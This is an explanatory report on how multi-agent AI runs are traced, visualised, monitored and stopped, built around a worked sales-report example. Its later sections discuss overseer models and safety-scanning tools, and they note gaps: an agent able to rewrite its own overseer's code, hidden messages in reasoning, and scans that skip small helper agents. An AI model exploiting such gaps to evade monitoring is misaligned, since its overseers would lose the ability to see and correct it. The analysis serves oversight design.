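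In OpenTelemetry, a program should record a workflow only if it can tell the workflow apart from an agent. In CrewAI, a "crew" is a group of agents, not an agent itself, so a run of the crew should appear as `invoke_workflow`. In ADK, Google's framework, the part that coordinates the agents is itself an agent and appears as `invoke_agent`. Two systems with nearly the same design can therefore have different trees, only one of which has an agent at the top. The climbing method needs an extra rule for workflows, because if it skips workflow spans as it skips tool spans, a crew's agents will look like several separate runs. Software can avoid this by drawing the workflow at the top, with a label showing that it isn't an agent.

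The conventions also have fields that identify the agent:

- `gen_ai.agent.name` is a readable name, such as "Math Tutor".
- `gen_ai.agent.id` is an identifier for the agent, such as the one that a remote service assigns when a developer creates it.
- `gen_ai.conversation.id` identifies a conversation, so that software can group the traces of several requests from the same user.

Programs should fill in the name and the conversation identifier when they have them, and the agent identifier where it applies. None of the three reliably identifies one agent working on one task. According to tianpan.co, the agent identifier usually comes from the vendor and stays the same from task to task. If Search-1 and Search-2 were two copies of one stored agent, they could share an agent identifier and perhaps a name, and only their span identifiers would be certain to differ.

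The same fields help when an agent is called by two others, as when Claude Code's main agent resumes a subagent that another subagent started. Each call has its own span and parent, so the trace can record both callers. A shared agent or conversation identifier can show that the two spans belong to the same agent.

Software companies don't all interpret the fields the same way. Honeycomb, which sells observability tools, tells developers that the calling agent should emit the `invoke_agent` span and put its own name in `gen_ai.agent.name`. In its example, an orchestrator calls a billing agent, and the span is titled "invoke_agent billing_agent" but has the agent name "orchestrator". OpenTelemetry uses the agent name to form the title, so under its convention both would contain "billing_agent". If a program followed Honeycomb's advice and a reader's software followed OpenTelemetry's convention,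 the Researcher's span in the table would be labelled "Coordinator".

### No standard field for the caller

The April 2026 text had no field for the agent that made the call, so software could identify the caller only from the parent span. The official list of fields, which OpenTelemetry left in place when it moved the conventions to a new repository, has no such field either. According to tianpan.co, OpenTelemetry is reluctant to duplicate what the parent span already provides. This is reasonable, because two records of the same fact can contradict each other. But with a separate field, software could read the caller directly instead of searching up through the parent spans, and could still identify it if a tool span was lost. The program could also leave the field empty for an agent like the Filter, which no other agent requested.

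Developers who need to know which agent called which have made up their own ways to record it. Drupal, which is free software for building websites, has add-on modules for AI agents. These modules write identifiers with special prefixes into the spans' general-purpose list of tags, as described in a proposal from Drupal's developers, *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*.

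| Prefix of the tag | What follows it | Proposed field |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| `ai_assistant_thread_` | the conversation with the user's assistant | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| `ai_agents_thread_` | a thread that an agent shares with its subagents | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, if there is no assistant thread |
| `ai_agents_runner_` | this run of the agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` |
| `ai_agents_caller_runner_` | the run of the agent that made the call | a new field such as `drupal.ai.caller_runner_id` |

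The tags contain everything a program needs to rebuild the tree. It can match each caller's identifier to the agent run that has it, without any climbing. But the program has to know the prefixes, and nobody had documented them. Each dashboard or debugging tool needed its own code to parse the tags. When the developers added the caller's prefix in July 2026, no existing tool could read it.

The proposal would copy the identifiers into proper fields and keep the old tags alongside them. Its author found no standard equivalent for the caller, which suggests that OpenTelemetry had not added one in the weeks after the move. The author thought that making each subagent's span a true child of its caller's span would probably be the right long-term solution, but left it for later because it would change the shape of traces that existing dashboards depend on.

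Even the standard fields in this plan need an explanation. Drupal would use `gen_ai.agent.id` to identify a single run of an agent, whereas OpenTelemetry's sample value identifies a stored assistant that can run many times. A tool that counts distinct agents by this field would get very different numbers from the two.

### A standard that is still a draft

OpenTelemetry has moved its conventions for generative AI out of its main collection and into a new repository. It no longer maintains the old web page, which now has only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, directing readers to the new repository. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, dates the new repository to 5 May 2026. According to Wang, the definitions moved in June, with version 1.42.0 of the main collection.

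The conventions were still in development after the move, although some readers took it for a final release. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, mistakenly reported on 22 June that the project had published a stable version. Wang found that the new repository still gave the conventions' status as "Development" in August and had published no official release by the 21st of that month. On 4 December, Holloran found that everything in the repository still had that status. Shah's sample code also uses the field `gen_ai.system`, which OpenTelemetry had already replaced in version 1.37.

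"Development" means names can still change, and some apparently have. The list OpenTelemetry left behind includes `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, while Holloran's code from December calls what seems to be the same field `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. Holloran advises developers to pin the version of their instrumentation and avoid dashboards they can't easily rename.

Old names will also stay in use for some time. OpenTelemetry asks libraries that follow version 1.36 or earlier of its naming conventions to keep their existing names unless a developer chooses the newer ones. This keeps existing dashboards working, but one company's agents may produce some traces with old names and others with new ones.

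In May 2026 Groves ranked libraries by how closely they follow the conventions, though Groves calls the ranking "Personal Totally Objective" and Datadog competes with some of the companies on it. Microsoft's Agent Framework and a few others came close to the standard. Langfuse and OpenInference replaced the standard names with their own, so a program that searches their output for `gen_ai` fields would miss the agents. OpenLIT recorded tool calls as details of the parent span, so its traces lack the separate tool span that would show whether a model had asked for an agent. Sentry's sample trace labels model calls `gen_ai.request` instead of OpenTelemetry's `chat`.

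OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes an attempt to speed up instrumentation with a team of AI agents. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the instrumentation and check its output against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code. Context propagation can also fail when an agent starts as a separate program on the same machine, because it receives no web request and so has no traceparent line to read. The caller can put the context in an environment variable (a setting that a program receives when it starts), but in 2026 OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to make that method stable.

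When names don't match, software usually gives no warning. The dashboard shows zeros or an empty tree, so the developer may conclude that no agent ran. Groves therefore recommends checking the raw spans before trusting any product's claim of compatibility.

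## What do the visual tools show, and what does each view hide?

A stored trace is a list of spans, which a viewing tool has to turn into something a person can read. *Viewing traces*, Laminar's manual for its viewing tool, mentions traces with thousands of spans, so any readable view leaves out most of the record. The common views differ in what each mark on the screen represents and what its position means.

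| View | One mark stands for | Position and lines |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Indented tree | a span, as a row | each row is below its parent and further to the right |
| Timeline, or waterfall | a span, as a bar | the left end gives the start, and the length gives the duration |
| Graph of one run | a span or step, as a box | an arrow connects a parent to its child, or one step to the next |
| Merged graph | all steps that share a name, as one box | an arrow means that a step of the first kind led to one of the second at least once |
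| Conversation replay | a message, model response or tool result | the reader goes from top to bottom, and subagents appear as blocks within the text |

### Trees and timelines

In the sales example, the indented tree shows that the Researcher invoked both searches. It doesn't show that the searches ran at the same time, or that the Writer started only after the Researcher had finished. A timeline does:

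```
             0 s       25 s      50 s      75 s      100 s
Coordinator  ██████████████████████████████████████████████
  Researcher   ███████████
    Search-1     ██████
    Search-2     ████
  Writer                    █████████████████
    Reviewer                                 ██████████████
```

The two searches overlap, and the Reviewer continues after the Writer has finished. The Coordinator's bar fills the whole width because it includes time spent waiting for other agents, so its length doesn't mean the Coordinator was slow. The bars don't show the old sales figure. The Writer started five seconds after the Researcher finished, so information may have passed between them, but the timing doesn't prove it.

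The indentation can mislead if the viewer sorts rows strictly by start time. If each search agent calls a tool named web_search, the rows would read Search-1, Search-2, web_search, web_search, and both tool calls would seem to belong to Search-2. OpenSearch's *Agent Graph & Path*, a manual page for an open-source search and monitoring program, describes a timeline with chronological rows indented by depth. It also describes how the timeline, a tree and a graph share one selection, so a reader who clicks a tool call in the timeline can see its parent in the tree.

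OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a recorded run in which a root agent started two subagents. The run took 1 minute 37 seconds and contained 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The printed tree groups the root agent's six model responses on one row and its three calls to wait for the subagents on another, which hides the order in which they happened. The timeline shows the order but not token use. Subagents A and B have bars of almost the same length because they took 24 and 21 seconds, but A used 34,540 tokens and B used 89,971.

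In OpenAI's dashboard, an agent's duration includes its subagents' work, but its token count doesn't. The root agent's 127,957 tokens are therefore only about half of the 252,468 used in the whole run.

One trace may cover only part of a conversation. The hosting company Cloudflare produces a new trace for each turn, meaning one request to an agent and its response. If the user of the sales report questioned the figure the next day, the question and the original search would be in separate traces. Honeycomb's *Agent Timeline* puts all traces with the same conversation identifier on one time axis and groups the spans by agent name, then by type of operation. A reader can follow the Researcher through the whole conversation, but has to open a separate view of the traces to see how the spans nest.

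This grouping depends on how developers name their agents, and the manuals give conflicting advice. Honeycomb tells developers to give every agent in a multi-agent system a unique name, because its timeline can't separate agents that share one. Cloudflare recommends one name for all instances of the same agent, because names based on a request or a user fill the dashboard with too many agents. If two copies of a search agent shared a name, as Cloudflare advises, Honeycomb's timeline would show their work as that of a single agent.

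### Graphs of one run and merged graphs

OpenSearch draws a graph with the root span at the top and arrows from parents down to children. Each box shows the span's name, a small bar for its share of the total time, and a red badge if the span failed. The arrows show the same parent-child relations as the tree, so the graph adds no connections. OpenSearch also puts siblings side by side at the same depth, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the Researcher and the Writer worked in parallel.

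OpenSearch colours each box by its OpenTelemetry operation name, with blue for agents, orange for model calls and purple for tools. Its list of colours doesn't include `invoke_workflow`, so a CrewAI crew would be grey, the colour for "Other". The model calls in Sentry's sample trace would also be grey, because they use their own operation name, which isn't on the list either.

In a merged graph, a box no longer stands for one event. Langfuse's *Agent Graphs* documents both kinds for the same trace. The expanded graph has one box per call, and loops unroll into a chain. The aggregated graph, which Langfuse shows first, has one box per step name with a counter, and draws loops as loops. Suppose that both search agents were simply called Search, and that the Reviewer sent the first draft back to the Writer. A merged graph of the run might look like this:

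```
Coordinator ──> Researcher ──> Search (2)
     │
     └────────> Writer (2) <──> Reviewer (2)
```

The aggregated graph shows what the system does, and it would stay just as compact if the Researcher started 50 searches. But it helps little in finding what went wrong in this run, because it doesn't show which search returned the old figure, whether the two searches ran in parallel or one after the other, or whether the figure was already in the first draft. Langfuse recommends the aggregated graph for understanding an agent's structure and the expanded graph for following a particular run.

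### Where the arrows come from

Tools such as OpenSearch use the parent fields of spans to draw their arrows. This works for any trace with intact parent fields, but systems put subagents in different places. Anthropic's Claude Code nests a subagent's work under the tool call that started it. In OpenAI's example, the subagents are directly under the root agent, beside the tool calls named spawn_agent_call. Both trees lead to the right invoker, but software that checks whether a model requested a subagent by looking for a tool span between the two agents would wrongly reject OpenAI's subagents.

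Other arrows come from the framework. In LangGraph, developers declare a program's steps and the permitted routes between them. Langfuse automatically shows a graph for programs that use its LangGraph integration. A declared graph can include routes that a given run never took, so readers need to know whether an arrow means "may lead to" or "led to". For other programs, Langfuse infers the graph from the timing and nesting of the recorded steps. An arrow based on timing may mean only that one step came after another.

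Developers can also record the connections themselves. Grafana's *Instrument agent dependencies and workflows* describes two graphs made this way. In the Dependencies graph, each box is one model response, and the program lists the earlier responses that it depends on. In the Workflow graph, each box is a larger step such as planning or retrieval, which may contain several model responses or none. One response can list several others, so this graph can show the join that a tree can't:

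```
Search-1's answer ─┐
                   ├─> Researcher's summary ─> Coordinator's request ─> Writer's draft ─> Reviewer's check
Search-2's answer ─┘
```

This is the only one of these drawings in which a reader can follow the old sales figure from Search-2 to the Reviewer. But a developer has to add code that passes the identifiers along, and if the program declares no dependencies, Grafana shows the responses as unconnected boxes. The arrows also have more than one meaning. Grafana suggests using them when a planner creates work for another agent, which is close to an invocation, and when a reviewer rewrites an earlier response, which is a flow of information. The arrows don't show which sentence of the earlier response mattered.

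### Replaying the conversation

The old figure is in the text of a search result, so a reader eventually has to read that text to find it. Cloudflare offers a session replay alongside its waterfall. The waterfall shows when each operation in a single turn started and which operation called it, with a subagent's work placed under the operation that invoked it. The replay shows the messages, reasoning, tool calls and subagent activity for the whole session.

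Laminar shows a similar view, the transcript, by default. It leaves out spans that only hold other spans, and shows each subagent as a card with its name, duration, cost, task and the start of its final message. Clicking a card opens the subagent's own conversation. Laminar argues in its manual that a tree gives every row the same weight, so in a run with six to ten subagents and dozens of tool calls, the reader scrolls through an outline to work out what happened. Laminar sells the transcript view and reports no test of it.

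In the sales example, the Researcher's card would show a plausible summary. The reader would have to open it, and then the card for Search-2 inside it, to find the page from the previous year. The replay is the best view for judging whether an agent's answer followed from what it had read. It shows parallel work poorly, because text has to list one search after the other. Laminar itself refers readers to the tree for the exact nesting.

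A replay also can only show text that the software stored. Of two frameworks that Cloudflare supports, Think stores messages and tool results only if a developer asks for them, while Flue stores them unless a developer turns this off. Long messages may be cut off at the end, and Cloudflare warns that traces are "not a complete or lossless record" of a conversation. When a message in a replay is blank or short, the agent may therefore have written more.

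### What researchers have drawn and tested

Two demonstrations from the same research group, both presented at AAAI 2026, show more than parent-child links. *AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits a run into two linked graphs. The action graph shows each model operation as a box, in time order, with arrows for the flow of information. The component graph shows how agents, tools and memories connect, but not when they acted. Clicking on an action highlights the components involved. AgentSeer builds both graphs from spans by fixed rules, so the same trace always produces the same graphs. The demonstration used six agents that analysed an online shop's sales.

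The companion tool uses a language model to find the connections in a trace. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues) defines six kinds of box (agent, task, tool, input, output and human) and a separate kind of arrow for each relation, such as an agent performing a task, a task being part of a larger one, or an agent consuming an input. These arrows are much less ambiguous than Grafana's, but the model can misread the trace. AgentGraph therefore links every box and arrow to the lines of the trace that support it. Readers can use these links to check the arrows shown, but not to find arrows the model missed.

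Neither paper reports a user study. *AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does, but the agents it visualises don't invoke each other. The 25 agents walk around a simulated town, talk and remember things. AgentLens draws each agent as a coloured curve, with time running from left to right and location on the vertical axis. Curves move together when agents interact. A second view shows what one agent perceived, thought and did, and a third replays the town on a map. To suggest causes, AgentLens uses links in the log where they exist, and otherwise connects an event to earlier events with similar wording.

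Fourteen people, mostly university students, solved tasks with AgentLens and with a simpler system that had a map replay and plain text logs. The order of the two systems was random.

| Task | Result with AgentLens, compared with the simpler system |
| :-- | :-- |
| Two questions about a single agent | 33% and 50% less time |
| Two questions about interactions between agents | 78.3% and 53.2% less time |
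| Two questions about the cause of an agent's behaviour | 39.4% and 71.6% less time; on the harder question, over 42% of participants failed with the simpler system |
| Tracing how a topic spread | 9 of 14 succeeded; nearly all thought it impossible with the simpler system |

These large differences don't show that a graph beats a list, because AgentLens also had keyword search, written summaries and automatic cause tracing, which the text logs lacked. Most participants began the last task with the keyword search, so the search may explain much of the difference. A fair test would give both groups the same search and summaries and change only the drawing. None of the three papers includes such a comparison, so they give a developer little reason to prefer a graph when a tree or a searchable list already answers the question. Participants gave AgentLens 67.5 out of 100 on a standard usability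 questionnaire.

In the simulated town, an agent called Sam learned about a party without talking to anyone, and a user of AgentLens worked out that Sam had overheard two others in the same room. Working agents can also pass on information indirectly. Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers, and according to Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, all agents in a session share one file system. If Search-2 saved the old figure in a file and the Writer read it, there would be no invocation or message between them to draw.

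### What the makers of agents show

Until recently, outside tools had trouble recording subagents' events in this service, where each agent has its own thread, a separate stream of events. LangChain's *Trace with Claude Managed Agents* explained that its integration recorded only a session's top-level events because the subagents' events arrived in a different stream. Anthropic's API lists all of a session's threads, with the main thread first and the others in the order they started, but that order alone doesn't show which agent started which.

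On 14 October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta of direct trace export. It covers Managed Agents, programs that call Claude through the Messages API, and programs that use Anthropic's software libraries. The export sends every agent turn, model call and tool use to the customer's own tool as an OpenTelemetry trace, with identifiers, durations and token counts. Customers can choose destinations such as Langfuse, Grafana and Honeycomb, which give quite different views of the same run. In November, Daws (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* that MLflow, which also supplies AgentSeer with its spans, was another destination.

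The export uses OpenTelemetry's names for agent operations, which Claude Code doesn't fully use yet. Honeycomb notes that Claude Code's spans still have names beginning with "claude_code" and don't include the agent's name, so Honeycomb's timeline would show all of Claude Code's agents under "Unknown" unless the customer adds a step that fills in the names. The parent fields are intact, so a tree of the same run would still show which agent started which. By default, Claude Code's traces omit the text its agents read and write, so a conversation replay would show little.

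Anthropic promises in *New in Claude Managed Agents* that customers can trace in the Claude Console "which agent did what, in what order, and why". The Console's manual describes a list of sessions, a chronological view of events that only developers and administrators can open, and details of each tool call. *Agent view* describes a Claude Code screen that groups sessions by whether they need input, are working or have finished. This list of jobs is probably enough for someone with several independent tasks.

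OpenAI offers both a dashboard and an export in OpenTelemetry's format, though it builds a trace only after a turn has ended. Customers can also start from an action and work back to the agent that took it. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* explains that each recorded command has the identifier of a turn, and that the turn has the identifier of the subagent that ran the command. If the subagent field is empty, the root agent ran it. This lookup is a quicker way to find out which agent deleted a file than any diagram.

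### Nested agents in safety evaluations

People who test AI models also need to read agent runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops Inspect, a program for such tests. The *Log Viewer* page of Inspect's manual describes a view of each test case with tabs for messages, scoring and other data, and ways to filter and sort by score. The view is essentially a conversation replay, and the page describes no tree of agents.

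Inspect Scout, a companion tool, shows nested agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* presents it as the institute's own open-source software for analysing transcripts. According to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, part of Scout's manual, Scout turns a flat list of events into a tree of agents, tools and scoring steps, called a timeline. A sample Claude Code session becomes five conversations, one for the main agent and one for each of four subagents. The tree can also keep the agent's abandoned attempts as side branches.

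Scout mainly uses the tree to have a language model review each agent separately. A researcher writes a question, such as whether the agent behaved harmfully, and the model answers it for each agent. The researcher can limit how many levels the model reads. At depth one, it reads only the main conversation, and at depth two it also reads the agents directly below. In the sales example, a scan at depth two would include the Researcher and the Writer but miss Search-2. Scout scans every level by default, but always leaves out small helpers that take a single turn under different instructions. This could exclude a helper like the Filter, which checked web pages for Search-2, and the scan would then miss any mistake it made.

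Reading each agent's conversation separately works well for errors that are visible within one conversation. A model reading Search-2's conversation could notice that the page was a year old, but it would miss this if it read only the Writer's, where another agent states the figure confidently and gives no date.

### Hundreds of agents

A task at Moonshot AI's limit of 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls would produce a tree with at least 4,300 rows, which is over 100 screens at 40 rows each. A graph would be no easier to read. OpenSearch lets readers zoom out to a tenth of the normal size and provides a small overview map, but the names in the boxes would hardly be legible at that size. Lu and colleagues already had trouble keeping the curves of their 25 agents from crossing, and expected more agents and longer runs to make this worse.

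Tools therefore have to show less, either by collapsing branches, as Laminar does with its cards, or by merging steps with the same name, as Langfuse does. Both methods work best when the hidden agents behave alike. If one of 300 search agents returns an outdated figure, its card looks like the other 299, and a merged graph shows it only as part of a count.

Filters have a similar weakness. Honeycomb can hide everything except spans with errors, which is useful when a tool has crashed. But this would also hide Search-2 and the agents in Sentry's case of the one-sided analyses, because they all finished normally. Honeycomb is also testing automatic summaries of failures, repeated attempts, delays and token costs, but these would not cover a wrong number that an agent found quickly and with few tokens.

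For the old sales figure, a text search would probably be more useful than any drawing. Searching the trace for "4.1 million" would find Search-2's answer, the Researcher's summary, the Coordinator's request and the Writer's draft, and sorting the results by time would put the source first. Laminar lets users query the stored spans directly, and the same query works for 3 agents or 300. The search only works if the software stored the text and the reader already suspects the figure. It would also miss an agent that rounded the figure to "about four million".

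## How can people or software watch a run and intervene before it ends?

In the sales example, Search-2 returned the old figure at 10:00:19 and the Reviewer published the report at 10:01:52, so a person or program had 93 seconds to prevent the mistake. Doing so would have required an up-to-date tree, the state of each agent in it, and a way to message or stop an agent, most of which an ordinary trace doesn't provide.

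### What a live view needs

A tracing library normally sends a span only after it closes, so a subagent's span reaches the database before the span of a parent that is waiting for it. At 10:00:20, the database would contain Search-2's span but not the Researcher's or the Coordinator's, and software could not yet connect Search-2 to either of them. Search-1 would have no agent span because it was still running. A live view therefore needs one event when an agent starts, with its invoker's identifier, and another when the agent ends.

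OpenAI's service for hosted agents sends such events. One event reports each new subagent, and the record of the call that created it identifies the agent that requested it. Other events show that an agent has messaged, waited for or interrupted another. A completed "create" call means only that the subagent exists, and a "wait" call can complete before the subagent has finished its task. The events can omit the text of messages.

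The view also has to show whether each agent is running, is waiting, has returned or has been cancelled. At 10:00:20, Search-1 is running, Search-2 has returned, and the Researcher and the Coordinator are waiting. Someone who wants to send a correction needs to know whether the agent is running or waiting, because a waiting agent may not read the message until the work it is waiting for ends. Anthropic's Claude Code has a key combination that moves this work to the background where possible, so that the agent can read the message sooner.

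Displayed states can be wrong because an agent that crashes may never send its end event. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, a manual page for an open-source agent program, warns that a missing end time doesn't prove that a subagent is still alive. If OpenClaw can't confirm that any process is running the subagent, it stops counting it as active after two hours, or later if the subagent has a longer time limit.

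Users of the programming tool Cursor have reported that it showed the wrong status for subagents. *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing* describes finished subagents that, about two hours later, the panel still showed as starting. *Subagents false complete*, by Artemonim, describes a running subagent that Cursor marked as completed once the user opened it. These are individual bug reports from 2026, so they don't show how common the problem is.

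Finally, each agent needs an address. *Codex Source Dive (III)*, a blog post on the source code of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, explains that every subagent there has a path such as `/root/schema_audit`. Other agents use the path to reach it in different ways:

- `send_message` leaves information for the agent without necessarily waking it.
- `followup_task` gives it work, and can wake it if it is idle.
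- `interrupt_agent` cancels what it is doing now.

In Codex, all agents in a tree share one control object, which lists them and limits their number. Codex also stores the links between parent and child agents, so it can rebuild the tree after a restart.

### A model that watches the tree

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an early system in which a second model watches the agent tree and can intervene. The system is a programming agent that edits its own code. It runs on a set of tests, stores the results, and has the best version so far choose and write an improvement. One round of editing could take about an hour, during which the main agent passed work to subagents without human guidance. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, the first version solved 17% and the best later version solved 53%.

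A person can follow a run on a web page that shows events and the call graph (here, the agent tree), according to the project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The user can click an event for details, collapse a subagent's part of the trace, and read messages from the second model, called the overseer.

The overseer runs alongside the agents and checks on them every 30 seconds by default, or on key events. It receives the call graph and the stream of model messages, tool calls and results, with long texts cut short (to about 50 characters per message in the printed examples). It is prompted to assess whether the agents are making progress, repeating themselves or departing from the task. It can then place a message in the context of a running agent or of any agent above it, or cancel an agent. It also leaves notes for its next check.

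The prompt discourages cancellation because a replacement will often have to start from scratch. The overseer must warn an agent at least once before cancelling it, and must tell the parent the reason for the cancellation. In a sample judgement, a subagent kept looping while trying to install a program and had ignored an earlier warning, so the overseer cancelled it and advised its parent to start another with clearer instructions. The overseer needed the record of invocations to know which agent to inform.

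Even a model needs to read the call graph carefully. In one printed example, the total duration is 249.9 seconds, although the main agent finished in 134.4 seconds. The total adds up every agent's time, including the time the main agent spent waiting for the others. An overseer that mistook it for elapsed time would think the run lasted almost twice as long as it did.

Robeyns and colleagues present this observability as a key safety measure. People can inspect the agents' reasoning, actions and invocations, and developers can tell the overseer which behaviours justify cancelling an agent. The overseer can also use a different model from the agents it watches. Because the system changes only its code and prompts, not the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it should be difficult, though not impossible, for the model to hide messages in its written reasoning. They write that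 observability alone would be "clearly inadequate" if a system also updated its weights. They suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks to check each new version before it edits the next one.

Even when the weights stay fixed, the argument has a gap, because the paper lists the oversight mechanisms among the parts that the agent may improve. The agent can therefore rewrite the code of its own overseer. The paper also doesn't measure how many problems the overseer caught or missed, or how often it interrupted an agent that was doing well. The rise in test scores doesn't show how well the overseer worked, because it was there from the first version. Its prompt is mostly about wasted effort, and an overseer that is good at spotting loops might not spot an agent that was trying to do harm.

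### Going back and changing a message

AGDebugger lets a person watch a run and intervene before it ends. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) first interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built multi-agent systems. The developers read saved text files of 50 to more than 100 messages and had to restart the whole run to test a change.

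In AGDebugger, the agents' messages pass through one queue. The user can let the queue run, pause it, or release one message at a time, and can send a new message to one agent or to all of them. AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before it processes each message, which allows the user to return to an earlier point:

1. The user pauses the run, finds an earlier message and edits it, or leaves it unchanged to try again.
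2. AGDebugger restores the agents to their saved states from just before that message.
3. It opens a new branch that shares all earlier messages with the old one.
4. It puts the message back in the queue, and the agents continue from there when the user resumes the run.

An overview shows each branch as a column with one box per message. A dash marks where the branch begins, and messages shared with the previous branch are faded. In the sales example, the user could return to the Researcher's request to Search-2, add "use only this year's figures", and compare the two columns from that point on.

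AGDebugger restores state only approximately. For an agent that browses the web, it saves the page address and scroll position, but not everything happening inside the page. It also can't take back an email an agent has sent.

Epperson and colleagues tested the tool on a team of five agents and two questions that the team consistently got wrong. One question was how many at-bats a certain baseball player had in 1977. The failed runs contained 71 and 90 messages.

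| | First part | Second part |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Participants | 6 | 8 others |
| Task | find the errors in two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a reduced version that couldn't reset | steer one failed run to the right answer, with a list of known errors |
| Time | 15 minutes per run | 30 minutes |
| Result | 5 of 6 preferred AGDebugger; the error descriptions were equally good with both versions | 2 of 8 reached the right answer |

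Participants in the second part rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5 on average, much higher than their results would suggest. Epperson and colleagues think the session may have been too short, and participants said that editing helped them understand the agents. Of their 24 edits, 14 added more specific instructions, and the rest either simplified an instruction or changed the plan.

It was often hard to tell whether an edit had worked. Models can answer differently each time, so a better result after an edit may be luck. The second part had no comparison group that reran the agents without edits. Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. Later edits sometimes had no visible effect, possibly because the model gave more weight to older messages. Some participants told the web agent to visit three sites, not knowing that it could carry out only one step per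 instruction.

The participants came from a single company, and the agents were much weaker than those of late 2026, which may follow corrections better. Both parts of the study began with runs that had already failed, so it doesn't show whether a person can spot an error while the agents are still working.

### Stopping the Researcher

Suppose that the user notices the old figure at 10:00:20 and stops the Researcher. The command affects four agents, each in a different way.

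| Agent | State at 10:00:20 | What should happen |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Coordinator | waiting for the Researcher | it learns that the user stopped the Researcher, and why |
| Researcher | waiting for Search-1 | the software cancels it |
| Search-1 | running | the software cancels it |
| Search-2 | returned | the software keeps the result for inspection but passes it no further |

It is safer to block new invocations below the Researcher before cancelling everything there. If the software cancelled Search-1 first, the Researcher might start a replacement before its own cancellation arrived. The software also has to look below agents that have already finished. If the user stopped the Writer at 10:01:30, the Writer would already be done, but the Reviewer would still be working on the report the Writer handed off.

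OpenClaw's documentation covers most of these cases. When a user stops a parent agent's run, OpenClaw cancels its children and their descendants and keeps queued ones from starting. Finished results remain available, but OpenClaw cancels their pending delivery so that the parent doesn't start working again. Commands that an agent deliberately started in the background keep running. If part of the cancellation fails, OpenClaw reports an error, and its `/stop` command also reports how many children it stopped and how many it didn't.

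These rules apply only to an explicit stop. If the parent finishes normally or times out, its children keep running, so a time limit on the Researcher would not stop Search-1.

Cancelling an agent doesn't undo what it has done. If Search-2 had saved the figure in a shared file, the Writer could still find it there. The waiting parent should also get a notice that gives the reason for the stop. A Coordinator that gets no reply might wait forever, and one that receives only an error might start a second Researcher, which could find the same outdated page.

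A stopped agent may also start again. In Claude Code, a message from Claude can restart a subagent that Claude stopped. If the user stopped the subagent, Claude Code normally rejects the message and returns a notice that the agent was cancelled. Cloudflare provides a command that immediately ends a running subagent but keeps its stored data, and the subagent restarts the next time a program calls it. This is useful for repairing a stuck agent, but a user might expect "stop" to be permanent.

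### Live controls in current tools

Claude Code has shown nested subagents as a live tree since June 2026, when Anthropic first let subagents start subagents of their own. Each row shows the number of agents below it and the path back to the main conversation. The user can open a row to read the subagent's conversation and write to it, or press a key to stop it. The June version allowed five levels of nesting. Anthropic's manual now gives three as the default, with at most 20 subagents running at once.

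The panel removes a subagent's row as soon as it finishes successfully, but keeps the row for 30 seconds if the subagent fails or is stopped. Search-2 finished normally, so it would disappear from the panel as it returned the wrong figure. The user could still open its conversation from a separate task list for the next 30 seconds.

OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that a Codex user can switch between the agents' conversations, but redirects or stops a subagent indirectly, by asking the main agent to do it. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes a panel that lists running and finished subagents separately. There, the user can read an ordinary subagent's conversation beside the parent's and can usually stop the subagent, but can't write to it. To correct Search-2 without stopping it, an OpenClaw user would have to send the correction through the parent.

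### Delay, false alarms and attention

An overseer that checked the sales run every 30 seconds would have three chances to catch the old figure before the Reviewer published it, but would probably miss it each time. The shortened record might include "sales 4.1 million" but not the date of the web page, and nothing else about the run looks unusual. If the overseer did detect a possible problem, the rule about warning first could delay its intervention by another 30 seconds. Publishing took two seconds and could easily happen between two checks.

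More frequent checks and longer extracts would help, but each check is another model call, and the record grows as the run goes on. Anthropic's agent view, the screen that lists separate Claude Code sessions, limits these calls. While a session is working, the screen updates its row at most every 15 seconds with text from the session's own output, without calling a model. A small model writes a new summary at the end of each turn, and every few minutes during a long one. These updates are enough to find a session that needs an answer, but they mostly show what the agent says about its own work, and the screen doesn't list subagents separately.

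Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. An overseer that runs every 30 seconds makes 120 checks an hour. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in the hour would be about 70%. Some false alarms will be hard to avoid because a waiting agent looks like a stuck one. In one of the runs that Robeyns and colleagues print, a subagent waited 120.3 seconds for a command that then failed. Until it failed, an overseer would have had trouble telling that command from a slow test that was about to succeed. It makes sense to warn first when the only danger is wasted time, because a needless warning does little harm and a needless cancellation can throw away all of a subagent's work.

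People can notice things that an overseer's prompt doesn't mention, but they read slowly. In AGDebugger's first test, participants read for about 10 minutes before making an edit, but the whole sales run takes less than two minutes. With 20 subagents running at once, nobody could read everything as it appeared.

Pausing the run before an action that can't be undone makes better use of a person's attention. Epperson and colleagues recommend safeguards for these actions, such as a check before the agent carries one out. In Claude Code, developers can have a script run before any tool call, including calls by subagents. A script that paused only calls to the publish tool would give the user time to check the report without following the searches.

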